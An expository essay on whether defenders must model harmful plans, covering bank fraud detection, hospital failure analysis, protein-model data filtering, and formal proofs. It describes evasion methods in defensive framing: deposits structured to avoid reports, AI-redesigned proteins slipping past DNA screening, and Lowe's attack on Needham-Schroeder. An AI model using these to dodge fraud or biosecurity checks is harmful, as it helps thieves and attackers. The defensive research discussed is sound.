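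This method involves generating harmful plans. To estimate how well the deposits fit the goal of avoiding a report, the program has to construct a schedule of deposits that would avoid one. As *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) explains, the method needs two such plans for every goal, so the work grows with the number of goals on the list.

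Other methods recognise goals without constructing plans. Some use landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. For example, a hacker who wants to steal a file has to gain access to the server that holds it. A program can derive landmarks from the description of the available actions, check which ones the observed actions have achieved, and rank the goals accordingly. *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (2016) reports that its method was more accurate than Ramírez and Geffner's in most of its tests, and that theirs took two to ten times as long. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) also describes landmark methods as fast and accurate.

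Recognition therefore supports the weak version of the claim that defence requires modelling, but not the strong one. A program that recognises a thief's goal has to represent the goal and the steps that lead to it, but it doesn't have to generate a complete plan. This is true even when the thief finds a new route, because that route passes through the same landmarks. But as with an attack graph, an ordinary planner could use the same description to generate the plan.

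A large language model can also attempt plan recognition by reading a customer's records and messages, without an explicit list of goals. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* that such models judge a harmful aim less reliably when they have to infer it from scattered pieces than when someone states it outright.

### Looking for unusual behaviour instead

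Anomaly detection does not use the list of plans. The bank starts with a record of past payments, nearly all of them honest, and describes each one by a few numbers, such as the amount, the time of day and how long the customer has held the account. A program then measures how far each new payment lies from the most similar payments in the record. If the distance exceeds a threshold the bank has chosen, the program flags the payment and a member of staff investigates.

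Nobody has to describe theft to build an anomaly detector, but designers usually draw on some knowledge of it when they decide which numbers to record and what counts as far away. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 detectors that learn without labelled examples and found none that was statistically better than the others across 57 datasets. Each did well when its assumptions matched the kind of anomaly in the data. For instance, a method that compares each record with nearby records was the best at finding those that differed from their neighbours, but did badly when the anomalies formed their own cluster. A designer who knows roughly what fraud looks like can choose a suitable detector, though this takes much less knowledge than describing a plan.

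Anomaly detection can catch schemes that nobody has described. In the scheme with six acquaintances, six accounts that have never received much cash each take in $4,500 and transfer it to the same person. A detector that records how money moves between accounts could flag this as unusual, even though no list of known schemes includes it. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) discusses the alternative, signature detection, in which people decide in advance what an attack looks like and software searches for it. In a large evaluation for DARPA, signature detectors' success rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to them. Axelsson adds that anomaly detection may catch insiders who abuse legitimate access, because such abuse is hard to write down as rules.

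Axelsson warns that an attacker may get around anomaly detection by gradually training the system to treat his activities as normal. An employee who deposits slightly more cash each month could build up to $9,000 without standing out from his own record. A restaurant owner wouldn't need to, because three deposits of $9,000 already look like his usual takings.

### False alarms

The main practical problem with anomaly detection is that honest customers also do unusual things, and they far outnumber thieves. Suppose a bank processes a million payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. The table compares an anomaly detector with a rule fitted to a known scheme. The figures are hypothetical.

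| | Anomaly detector | Rule for a known scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frauds caught | 99% | 90% |
| Share of honest payments wrongly flagged | 1% | 0.01% |
| Total alarms | about 10,100 | about 190 |
| Correct alarms | 99 | 90 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | about 1% | about 47% |

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the bank needs about 1,680 hours to check the anomaly detector's alarms and 32 hours to check the rule's. The anomaly detector catches nine more frauds, each requiring roughly 180 extra hours of checking. That could be worthwhile for a fraud of a million dollars but not for one of a few hundred.

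The comparison favours the rule because it assumes that nearly all the thieves use the scheme the rule describes. If half of the frauds followed a new scheme that the rule could not detect, the rule would catch only 45 of the 100. The anomaly detector might still catch 99 if the new scheme looked as unusual as the old one.

Axelsson made a similar calculation for a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be correct, even a system that catches every intrusion can wrongly flag no more than one harmless entry in 100,000. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are correct, and Axelsson expected that nobody would pay attention to them. The anomaly detectors he reviewed raised false alarms at least ten times as often as this limit allows, while the best signature detector came close to meeting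 it. His anomaly detector results came from a single study of systems that are now more than 25 years old, but the arithmetic applies to any detector of rare events.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson noted that few organisations relied on machine learning to find anomalies in network traffic, despite extensive research on it. They argued that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble its training examples than things that don't. They also pointed out that a detector reports unusual events, while its operator needs to know whether those events are attacks. To find out, the operator has to consider what an attacker could be trying to do. Anomaly detection can therefore postpone the need to model a harmful plan until someone investigates the alarm, but it often doesn't remove that need.

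### How much a few known cases help

A bank that has already caught some thieves can label their transactions and train a detector on them. Han and colleagues measured how much such labels help. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen anomaly above a randomly chosen normal record, so guessing would score 50%. With labels on only 1% of the anomalies in the training data, most methods designed to combine a few labels with many unlabelled records beat the best method that used no labels. Their median score was 76%. Ordinary classifiers had a median of 61% and mostly needed labels on 10% of the anomalies to beat the best method that used no labels.

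The benefit of labels depended on how much the anomalies resembled one another. Han and colleagues created four kinds of artificial anomalies. When the anomalies formed a cluster, a few labelled examples represented the rest well, and the labels helped. With the other three kinds, most detectors that used labels did worse than the best detector without them. Fraud probably resembles the cluster when many thieves copy one method, and resembles the other kinds when each thief improvises.

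Anomaly detection also becomes harder when thieves copy each other's schemes. When Han and colleagues repeated each anomaly six times, the median score of the methods without labels fell by 16%, because these methods assume that anomalies are rare. The scores of the methods that used labels barely changed. As a scheme spreads, it can therefore cost the bank more while becoming harder for an anomaly detector to find.

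Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) extended this work to 36 methods in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*. They also trained detectors on some kinds of anomaly and tested them on mixtures of those and unfamiliar kinds. If the known anomalies were obvious, specialised methods that learn from a few labels did best when no unfamiliar kinds appeared, but their performance dropped sharply as the share of unfamiliar anomalies rose. On one dataset, a specialised detector gave high scores to the kind it had trained on and scores near zero to unfamiliar anomalies close by. Detectors that modelled only normal records were generally stable whatever the mixture, but usually did no better than basic methods that use no labels.

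General-purpose models lost less accuracy after the change than the specialised methods did, and they remained competitive even when unfamiliar anomalies dominated. They included tabular foundation models, neural networks that developers train in advance on many tables of data so that they can classify new records from a few examples. This result partly answers the zero-prior argument, since a trained detector can sometimes recognise a kind of anomaly missing from its examples. It does so because the new kind resembles the old ones or differs from normal records in a similar way, and a thief who knows how the detector works would try to avoid both similarities.

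Results on these benchmarks are likely to overstate how well the same methods would work on fraud. *Universal Semantic Enhancement for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses 42 of the ADBench datasets to test detectors with just eight labelled anomalies. In those datasets, between 1% and 35% of records are anomalies. In the example of the million payments, only 0.01% were fraudulent. If 1% had been, half of the anomaly detector's alarms would have been correct instead of one in a hundred.

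A detector trained on labelled past cases may distinguish structuring from ordinary deposits without representing the reporting limit or what the customer will do next. Labels make detectors better at sorting transactions. This is some evidence that knowledge of past harm helps, but it does not show that a detector has to represent what a plan leads to.

### Simulated fraud

Banks keep their transaction data confidential, so researchers often use simulations instead of real cases. PaySim (2016) simulates mobile payments and is based on confidential real data. According to *Anti-Money Laundering Systems Using Deep Learning* (2025), its public dataset contains more than 6 million transactions over 31 days, about 8,000 of them fraudulent. *AMLNet* (2025) simulates individual customers, a small number of whom launder money by following set patterns. The simulator labels each suspicious transaction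 with its pattern, which investigators of real cases can rarely do with certainty.

In simulators of this type, programmers have to describe the harmful plans before the software can act them out, and any scheme they leave out is missing from the data. A detector trained on that data therefore depends on their descriptions, even though it may contain no explicit plan itself. *AMLgentex* (2025) notes that one earlier simulator supported only three patterns of money laundering. It also describes SynthAML, a dataset that researchers produced by fitting a statistical model to the records of a Danish bank, Spar Nord. This approach needs no description of a launderer's plan, but the model learns from the cases the bank noticed, so the simulated data will probably lack the kinds the bank missed.

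In recent work, language models invent the fraud schemes themselves. In *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), researchers simulated a social platform on which language models played both ordinary users and a team of fraudsters, with one fraudster for every ten ordinary users. They told the fraudsters to deceive as many people as possible into transferring money but let them decide how. The fraudsters could recognise their accomplices' posts. The researchers also made them post as often as ordinary users, so that a detector could not identify them by activity alone. *FraudBench* (2026) stress-tests AI agents that do banking work against adaptive fraud.

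Simulated fraudsters that choose their own methods could, in principle, give a detector examples of schemes that no bank has yet seen. As with training on simulated attacks, a system other than the detector then has to generate the plans, which gives some support to the strong version of the claim. But the schemes a language model invents are useful to a bank only if real thieves would do something similar, and a detector's success against simulated fraudsters cannot show that they would.

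### Using both methods

Rules for known schemes and anomaly detection make different mistakes, so banks have a reason to use both. Axelsson traces proposals for combining them in computer security back to 1988. A bank can apply its rules to every payment and use the anomaly detector only to rank the payments that no rule has flagged. In the example above, the staff might have time to check the 200 payments with the highest anomaly scores as well as the rule's 190 alarms. If this caught three of the ten frauds that the rule had missed, 93 of the 390 alarms, or 24%, would be correct. The bank would get some protection against unknown schemes and would know in advance how much checking it would take.

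Another way to combine them is to give the anomaly scores to a classifier that also learns from known cases. Yao and colleagues tested one such method, XGBOD, and the classifier it is built on, XGBoost. They scored each method from 0 to 1, roughly the share of its alarms that were correct, averaged over different alarm thresholds. On tables of data with 1% of the known anomalies labelled, XGBoost scored 0.24, the typical method without labels scored 0.37, and XGBOD scored 0.48. With all of them labelled, XGBoost scored 0.86, and adding the anomaly scores barely helped. Anomaly detection was therefore most useful to the classifier when it had few past cases to learn from, as a bank would with a new kind of fraud.

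The staff who check the alarms also produce labels for the next round of training. Yao and colleagues found that labelling normal records as anomalies generally damages a detector more than labelling anomalies as normal. A bank should therefore be more cautious about labelling a customer a thief than about clearing him, at least in its training data. An investigator who works out how the six acquaintances are moving the employee's money can label their transactions and also write a new rule that covers other amounts and other numbers of acquaintances, so that the bank can check for the same scheme in future.

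## Predicting disease, medical error and biological threats

To predict the course of a disease, a doctor needs a causal model, which is a description of what leads to what, but usually doesn't have to work out anyone's intentions as a fraud investigator does. An illness has no aims and doesn't change course to avoid treatment. A doctor who knows that an inflamed appendix can burst and spread infection through the abdomen can compare the risk of operating today with the risk of waiting.

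The same is true of drug interactions. If a patient takes an amount $R$ of a drug each day, and the body clears the drug from a volume $V$ of blood each day, the concentration in the blood settles at about

$$C = \frac{R}{V}.$$

Suppose a patient takes 5 mg of a blood thinner a day and clears it from 5 litres of blood a day, so the concentration settles at 1 mg per litre. (These figures are illustrative.) If a new antibiotic halves the clearance, the concentration rises to 2 mg per litre and the patient may bleed.

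A pharmacy's software can warn a doctor about a dangerous drug combination only if it represents the combination and the harm it can cause. Taking both drugs counts as a harmful plan, even though neither the doctor nor the patient intends any harm. A poisoner could use the same information, but a developer who removed it from a model to hinder poisoners would also remove the model's ability to warn doctors.

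### Injuries that somebody caused

Diagnosing an injury that another person caused takes more than knowledge of disease. Abusive head trauma is an injury that someone inflicts on a young child by violent shaking, with or without a blow to the head. *Neonatal Abusive Head Trauma without External Injuries* notes that its symptoms, which include vomiting, irritability, lethargy and fever, are common in many illnesses of young infants. *Abusive Head Trauma Animal Models* cites a study of 173 children under three with inflicted head injuries, in which doctors missed 31% of the cases at the first visit. *Clinical and Forensic Investigation Protocols for Diagnosing Abusive Head Trauma* (Sacco, Gualtieri and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar figure, with doctors initially missing about a third of cases. The true share may be higher, because researchers can count a missed case only if somebody recognises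 it later.

These figures don't show why doctors missed the injuries. Doctors know that child abuse exists, and some may have considered it and found too little evidence. *Underestimating isolated bilateral hygroma as non-accidental head injury with dramatic consequences* describes a fatal case of missed abuse. Doctors found no outward signs of injury, and because an eye examination was normal, they did not take X-rays. According to the report, doctors' discomfort with the diagnosis, or even denial of it, can contribute to such errors.

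As in fraud detection, no evidence can raise the probability of an explanation that nobody is considering. In medicine, doctors also choose which evidence to collect, so a doctor who dismisses abuse too early may never order the test that would have revealed it. Similarly, a laboratory often looks for a particular poison only if a doctor asks it to.

Suspecting everyone would do harm too, since false diagnoses of abuse have serious consequences for families, as Sacco and colleagues warn. The doctor therefore has to consider abuse as a possible explanation and give it a realistic probability.

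A doctor who considers abuse has to allow for the possibility that somebody has invented an account to hide the cause of the injury. The doctor usually hears what happened from the parents, and *Neonatal Abusive Head Trauma without External Injuries* reports that in Korea, parents were responsible for 83% of child abuse. The doctor therefore needs a simple model of an adversary, someone who hurt the child and doesn't want the doctor to find out. The doctor doesn't have to reconstruct a plan to hurt the child, and often there wasn't one. The paper links the abuse of young infants to carers' rage at their crying.

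### Imagining how treatment could fail

Hospitals also harm patients by accident, and many try to predict how with failure mode and effects analysis, a method from manufacturing. AHRQ PSNet's *Using health care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2017) summarises a version that the US Department of Veterans Affairs adapted for health care. In the form described in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *QI Essentials Toolkit*, a team that includes people from every part of a process lists the steps of that process in order. The team then imagines how and why each step could fail and what would happen to the patient. It scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency and for how hard it would be to detect.

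Suppose the process is prescribing a blood thinner, and one possible failure is that the doctor overlooks the warning about the antibiotic. The team gives this failure a 9 for severity and a 3 for frequency. It also gives it a 7 for difficulty of detection, because the mistake might go unnoticed until the patient bled. The product, 9 × 3 × 7 = 189, is the failure's "risk priority number". The team calculates this number for every failure and deals with the highest-scoring failures first.

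Teams can apply the method to a safety measure as well as to a treatment. *Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology* describes a hospital that was changing how it supplied one medicine. The hospital scored the risk that staff would have only three concentrations to choose from at 9 × 5 × 9 = 405, and staff reluctance to adopt the new practice at only 120. It arranged for its pharmacy to prepare other concentrations in emergencies.

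Multiplying the scores is hard to justify because they are ranks. A rank shows which of two failures is worse but not how much worse. The company with two sites could multiply a 0.5 chance of an accident by goods worth 10 to get an expected loss, because both numbers measured quantities. By contrast, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe a frequency scale on which 8 means about once a month and 9 means once every three or four days. A failure that moves from 8 to 9 therefore becomes eight or nine times as frequent, while its risk priority number rises by only 12.5%.

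Very different dangers can also receive the same number. Scores of 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 3 for detection multiply to 60, as do scores of 2, 10 and 3, though only the first failure is likely to kill anyone. In another example, from Shebl and colleagues, 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both equal 192, but raising the severity score by one point in each gives 256 and 216.

Severity scores sometimes don't distinguish one failure from another. When staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs applied the standard definition of severity to health care processes, they kept getting a score of 10, because a failure is likely to injure a patient. Hospitals also disagree about which total scores call for action. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of children's hospital care, lists one study that treated totals above 150 as high risk and another that set the threshold at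 212.5.

The scoring matters less if the team has not thought of the failures that occur. Two teams from English teaching hospitals analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, and Shebl and colleagues compared the failures they listed with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had thought of. The remaining two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.

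The teams also expected failures to be more frequent and more severe than the incident reports suggested. This is weaker evidence against them, because staff don't report every incident, and someone who reports a mistake already knows whether it hurt the patient. The missed doses are stronger evidence, because the teams overlooked a failure that requires no elaborate chain of events, even though they had mapped the process accurately, as a researcher confirmed by watching staff at work. Shebl and colleagues concluded that such teams need information beyond their own experience. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* proposes that radiotherapy clinics use their own quality-control data to estimate how often failures happen and how hard they are to detect.

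Another way to help a team imagine failures is to ask it to suppose that the failure has already happened. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), in *Back to the Future*, asked people to explain events and varied whether the event was certain and whether it lay in the past or the future. Their explanations were fuller when the event was certain, but whether it was past or future made little difference. Gary Klein later promoted a similar exercise, the "premortem", in which team members imagine that their plan has failed badly and write down why. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it. Neither study showed that the reasons people imagine are the reasons plans fail, so it isn't clear that a premortem would have led the hospital teams to think of missed doses.

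A gap in a list of possible failures does less damage in a hospital than in a bank. If a hospital team leaves missed doses off its list, nurses won't miss doses any more often because of it, so the harm is limited to what those missed doses cause. The team will also eventually find the problem through incident reports. A thief who learns which method of theft a bank left off its list will use that method more often.

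### Protein models trained without viruses

A more direct way to test whether a defender needs knowledge of harm is to remove some of that knowledge and measure what the defender can no longer do. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. A protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain, much as an ordinary language model learns to predict words. In the process, it learns patterns in the chains that occur in nature, which help it estimate whether a mutation would stop a protein from working.

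Maiwald and colleagues trained models of the widely used ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion adjustable values. They trained some on a large public collection of proteins and others on the same collection without its viral proteins. Each model ranked mutations by their likely effect, and the researchers compared the ranking with laboratory measurements using rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

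In the largest model, leaving out the viral proteins lowered the average rank correlation by 0.124 across 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins. Results on 186 non-viral sets hardly changed. The loss on viral proteins was 0.068 in the next largest model, which has 650 million parameters, and was not statistically significant in the smaller models.

The gap widened with size because the models with viral data improved faster. Between the smallest and largest sizes, rank correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the models with viral data and by 0.071 for those without. On non-viral proteins, both kinds of model improved by about 0.23. General knowledge of proteins therefore gave the models without viral data about a third of the improvement on viral proteins that the other models made.

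The average loss combines very different results for different viruses. Six sets of measurements on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for a little over half of the total loss. This was the only family in which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any loss. Two other families with several sets each showed almost none. The unfiltered models also predicted retrovirus sequences better than those of other families, so they had the most ability to lose there.

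Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and data, so real differences between sizes are harder to distinguish from chance. They also tested only one design, ESM-2, which is worse at viral proteins than some other protein models. Further training on the filtered-out proteins took little compute and restored the lost performance, so the filtering was not a lasting safeguard.

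None of these models represents a harmful plan. Predicting that a viral protein would still work after a mutation is different from predicting what anyone would do with the virus. Maiwald and colleagues say that their tests measure capability on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. The filtering removed causal knowledge that someone might use in such a plan and that defenders also use.

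Vaccine design is the clearest example. The World Health Organization recommends strains for influenza vaccines twice a year, and manufacturers then have six months to produce and release the vaccines while the virus continues to change. *ViroGym* (Zhou, Golob and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effectiveness of seasonal influenza vaccines ranged from 19% to 60% between 2009 and 2025. In autumn 2023, COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness fell from a peak of 50.6% to 13.6%, largely because new variants appeared. A manufacturer that could predict which mutations would leave a virus able to spread, or help it escape existing immunity, could start preparing before the official recommendation. Surveillance teams could use the same predictions to decide which new variants to examine first.

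Protein models are not yet good enough to do this reliably. Zhou and colleagues tested them on 79 sets of laboratory measurements of viral mutations, and the best family of models had an average rank correlation of only 0.29. The ESM-2 family averaged 0.17, below the 0.21 for a simple table of how readily one amino acid replaces another in related proteins. Zhou and colleagues note that most such models were trained without viral sequences. But ESM-2's usual training data include them, so excluding viral sequences can't fully explain the poor results.

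A loss of 0.124 is substantial when correlations are this low, although the two studies used different measurements and scored the models differently. A defender whose predictions are already weak has little accuracy to lose. But a developer who filters a model today gives up a modest defensive benefit, and that loss will grow if unfiltered models continue to improve faster on viruses.

Some developers have already accepted this drawback. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the Evo models as covering only phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria.

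Ye and colleagues tested 66 models of DNA and RNA on tasks that matter for surveillance, such as identifying a virus's group and the kind of host it infects. Accuracy dropped sharply when the test used groups of viruses missing from the training examples, or viruses discovered later than those in the examples. Varied training data also mattered more than model size. A small model they trained on a wide range of species outperformed its much larger original version by 67.5%. This is only indirect evidence against leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data, since a developer could add variety without including them. But it suggests that making a model bigger isn't enough to make up for missing kinds of virus.

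A narrower filter would hinder defenders less. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some of the viruses from a model's training data, the model got worse mainly on the families they had removed. A developer could therefore leave out a short list of the most dangerous viruses and keep the model useful for work on the rest. People who defend against the listed viruses would still need another model. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models themselves or to the data needed to train them, so that vaccine researchers could use knowledge that a public model lacks.

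### Testing the software that screens DNA orders

A person who has designed a protein still needs DNA that encodes it, and laboratories commonly order DNA from companies that make it on request. The companies use software to compare each order with a list of potentially dangerous sequences. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that this screening works for known sequences and close variants but can miss a hazardous sequence that doesn't resemble anything on the list. Bank software that looks only for "several payments just under $10,000" has the same weakness.

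In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that AI could exploit this gap. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares the idea to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used publicly available design software to rewrite the amino acid sequences of proteins of concern while trying to preserve their structure, and checked whether the screening tools that DNA companies use would still flag the results.

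The tools did not reliably detect the redesigned proteins and missed thousands of them. The research team, which included people from DNA companies and makers of screening software, then spent ten months fixing the tools. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, they acted as both attacker and defender, trying to evade the software and then improving it. The repaired tools were much better at detecting the redesigned proteins most likely to work like the originals.

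The experiment was done entirely in computer simulation. Because nobody made the dangerous proteins, the study can't show how many would have worked and may have overstated the threat. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that the repaired tools largely held up under further tests, and cited reassuring laboratory results with harmless proteins.

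This supports the strong version of the claim better than medicine does. The companies already had a list of known dangers, but it did not reveal the weakness. The researchers found it by generating new examples, which they needed again to check whether their repairs worked. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said a significant challenge will be to predict dangerous proteins that people might create in future, which no list of existing proteins can include.

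The screening software, however, doesn't have to design anything. It only needs a description broad enough to cover what the design software can produce, and people can write and test that description elsewhere. Horvitz argues that future screening should depend on "what the sequence does, not just how it looks". Such software would have to represent more about the harm than today's lists do, but it still wouldn't have to generate a protein.

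The study also complicates the case for filtering design software. If developers had removed the software's ability to handle dangerous proteins, an attacker would have found it harder to evade the screening. But the researchers would also have had more trouble discovering that evasion was possible, and the weakness would have remained for anyone with better software to exploit.

The researchers had to decide how much of their work to reveal. They kept the project confidential while they prepared the repairs, and one of them, Jake Beal, asked the others who they could safely tell. For the 2026 follow-up, Wittmann and colleagues did not publish the sequences or the detailed screening results, and researchers who want them must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their trained models, the viral data they had removed and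 the code for restoring the lost ability. Publishing under such restrictions lets other defenders learn that a weakness exists, but makes it harder for outside scientists to check the results.

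## Judging safety without listing harmful plans: proofs and constraints

The researchers who tested DNA screening software had to design evasive sequences to find out what it missed. They would not have needed to if they could have proved that no dangerous sequence would get through. Such a proof removes the second premise of the argument that a defender must model harmful plans, because the outcome no longer depends on what the adversary does.

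### A rule that survives every step

Suppose a company wants its software to send a payment only after two different people have approved it. Engineers can prove that the software obeys this rule by finding an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the system can reach.

Take a single payment and two employees, Ana and Ben. The state of the system consists of the names on the approval list and whether the money has gone. The software permits two kinds of step:

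- **Approve.** An employee adds their current name to the list. If the name is already there, nothing changes.
- **Pay.** The software sends the money, provided that the list contains two different names.

The invariant is "if the money has gone, the list contains two different names". It holds at the start, because the money hasn't gone. Approving can't break it, because that step never removes a name or sends money. Paying can't break it either, because the software first checks that the list contains two different names. Since every permitted step preserves the invariant, it holds after any number of steps in any order.

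There are four possible approval lists (empty, Ana, Ben, or both), and the money has gone or it hasn't, which makes eight combinations. The system can reach five of them. In the other three, the money has gone with fewer than two approvals. The proof that rules out those three does not refer to a thief, and it would also work with a thousand employees.

Now suppose the company lets employees change their own names in the system, perhaps because some of them marry. The list still contains two names whenever the money goes, but the company wanted two people. The proof had relied on different names belonging to different people, and the new step makes that false. A program that searches through the permitted steps for a payment approved by only one person will find this:

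1. Ana approves the payment.
2. Ana changes her name to Anna.
3. Anna approves the payment.
4. The software finds two names on the list and sends the money.

Computer scientists call this a counterexample, and it is also a workable plan for fraud. The program generated the plan using only a description of the permitted steps and the state the company wants to avoid. If the software records a permanent employee number instead of a name, the proof works again.

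### Searching every state

A model checker automates this search. An engineer describes the starting state, the permitted steps and the property that should hold. The program explores the states the system can reach and either reports that the property holds in all of them or returns a sequence of steps that violates it. The search can become very large. With 20 employees instead of two, there are more than two million combinations of approvals and payment.

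The best-known success of this method concerns a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978. It lets two computers confirm each other's identity. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that user, and a secret key, which only that user can use to decrypt it. Suppose Ana wants to contact her bank and both already have each other's public keys. They exchange three messages:

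1. Ana sends the bank her name and a new random number, encrypted for the bank.
2. The bank sends back Ana's number and a random number of its own, encrypted for Ana.
3. Ana returns the bank's number, encrypted for the bank.

Each side appears to have proved its identity, because only the bank could have read Ana's number and only Ana could have read the bank's.

In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe (1996) tested the protocol with a model checker called FDR. He described what an intruder could do, without listing any attacks. The intruder can read or intercept any message, decrypt messages meant for him, send new messages using numbers he has learned, and replay messages he can't read. The intruder is also an ordinary user, so other people may contact him. Lowe then checked whether the bank could ever accept a session with Ana that she had not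 tried to start.

FDR found that it could. Suppose Ana contacts an online shop that a thief runs. She sends the shop her name and a random number, and the thief re-encrypts them for the bank. The bank replies with Ana's number and one of its own, encrypted for Ana. The thief can't read this reply, so he forwards it to Ana, who takes it for the shop's answer. She decrypts it and sends the bank's number to the shop, as the protocol requires. The thief passes the number to the bank, which concludes that it is talking to Ana.

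The protocol had been public for 17 years before anyone broke it, and there was already a mistaken proof that it was secure. Lowe's paper shows that a model checker can find the attack, but not that the model checker found it first, because he cites an earlier report of it.

Lowe used the attack to work out a repair. The bank includes its own name in the second message, so Ana will notice that the reply didn't come from the shop. FDR found no attack on the corrected protocol in a small system where the two honest users could each take part in one exchange. Lowe then proved by hand that if any larger system could be attacked, this small one could be too.

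Lowe describes the intruder by a few abilities, which together cover an unlimited number of attacks. But the attack FDR found depends on Ana choosing to contact the thief, so FDR would have missed it if Lowe had described the intruder only as an outsider.

### Proofs that cover every adversary

Lowe's intruder could not break the encryption itself. Paulson (2022) explains in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that such proofs treat encryption as perfect because no protocol could be secure otherwise. Cryptographers therefore need a separate argument that the encryption is secure.

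Katz and Lindell's *Introduction* (2023) describes making and breaking codes as an art that relied on creativity and personal skill until well into the 20th century. A designer could block every attack he thought of, and someone more inventive could still break his code. Goldreich's *Foundations of Cryptography* argues that designers can justify assumptions about an adversary's computing ability, but not about the adversary's strategy. Katz and Lindell ask for an exact definition of security, a precise statement of any unproven assumption, and a proof that the scheme meets the definition if the assumptions hold.

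One common definition takes the form of a game. The adversary, which can be any computer program, chooses two messages of equal length, such as "approve" and "decline". Someone tosses a coin to pick one, encrypts it and shows the adversary the result. The adversary then guesses which message it was. The encryption is secure if, for every program $A$ that can finish in a feasible time,

$$\Pr[A \text{ guesses correctly}] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon,$$

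where $\varepsilon$ is too small to be useful.

Cryptographers can't check every possible attack program, so they use a proof by reduction, which shows that any successful attack would also solve a problem they believe to be infeasible. Suppose Ana and her bank share a short secret key, and a generator stretches it into a long string of bits that looks random. Ana encrypts a message by writing it in bits and flipping each bit where the string has a 1. If the string were truly random, the encrypted message would be equally likely to be any sequence of bits, whatever she had sent, so an adversary trying to tell which of two messages she sent could do no better than guess at random. Any attack that did better against the generator's string could therefore be used to tell that string from a truly random one. Cryptographers assume, but have not proved, that no feasible program can do this.

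Suppose a program $A$ guesses correctly 60% of the time when Ana uses the generator. An engineer could use $A$ to test whether a string of unknown origin came from the generator. The engineer encrypts one of $A$'s two messages with the string, lets $A$ guess which one, and labels the string "generated" if the guess is right. Generated strings get this label 60% of the time, but random ones only 50%. The test therefore tells them apart better than chance, which contradicts the assumption, so no such $A$ can exist if the assumption is true.

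The proof doesn't depend on how $A$ works, so it also applies to attacks that nobody has invented. In an attacker-defender game, this means limiting the damage from the attacker's best move without finding that move. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) connected the two kinds of proof by showing that Lowe's corrected protocol resists arbitrary active attacks if its encryption and other components are provably secure.

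These proofs still depend on what the definition lets the adversary see and do. In the game above, the adversary sees one encrypted message and nothing else. Rescorla, in *SSL and TLS*, imagines someone who keeps papers in an unbreakable safe, while a hidden camera films the papers whenever they are taken out. A proof that the safe is unbreakable would be correct but of little use. *Provable Security in the Real World* (Degabriele, Paterson and Watson, 2011) warns that attacks that existing analyses don't cover can break protocols.

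This happened to SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. An attacker on a real network can deliver an encrypted message in fragments and watch how the receiving computer responds. Cryptographers' models of this kind of encryption had left out fragments, and researchers found attacks that exploited the gap. Cryptographers added fragments to the models after somebody had thought of a harmful plan that used them.

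### Starting from the loss

Many systems include people and organisations whose behaviour nobody can describe precisely enough for a proof. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) proposes a less formal method that concentrates on how a system could enter a vulnerable state and treats the threat that exploits that state as secondary.

At the company with two approvers, the analysts would first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as paying money the company doesn't owe. They would then identify the states that make such a loss possible and draw a diagram of who controls what. Managers set the rules, approvers instruct the software, and the software instructs the bank. For each instruction, they would ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or too short a time. For example, the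 instruction to pay is dangerous if it comes before the second approval.

The analysts wait until this step to ask what could cause the dangerous instruction, and they consider deliberate acts along with accidents. Software that refuses to pay without a second approval stops a confused clerk and a thief in the same way, so the analysts can design this constraint without knowing which of them they face. The method makes harmful plans less important to the early decisions, but the last step still requires people to think of some, and nobody can prove that they have thought of them all.

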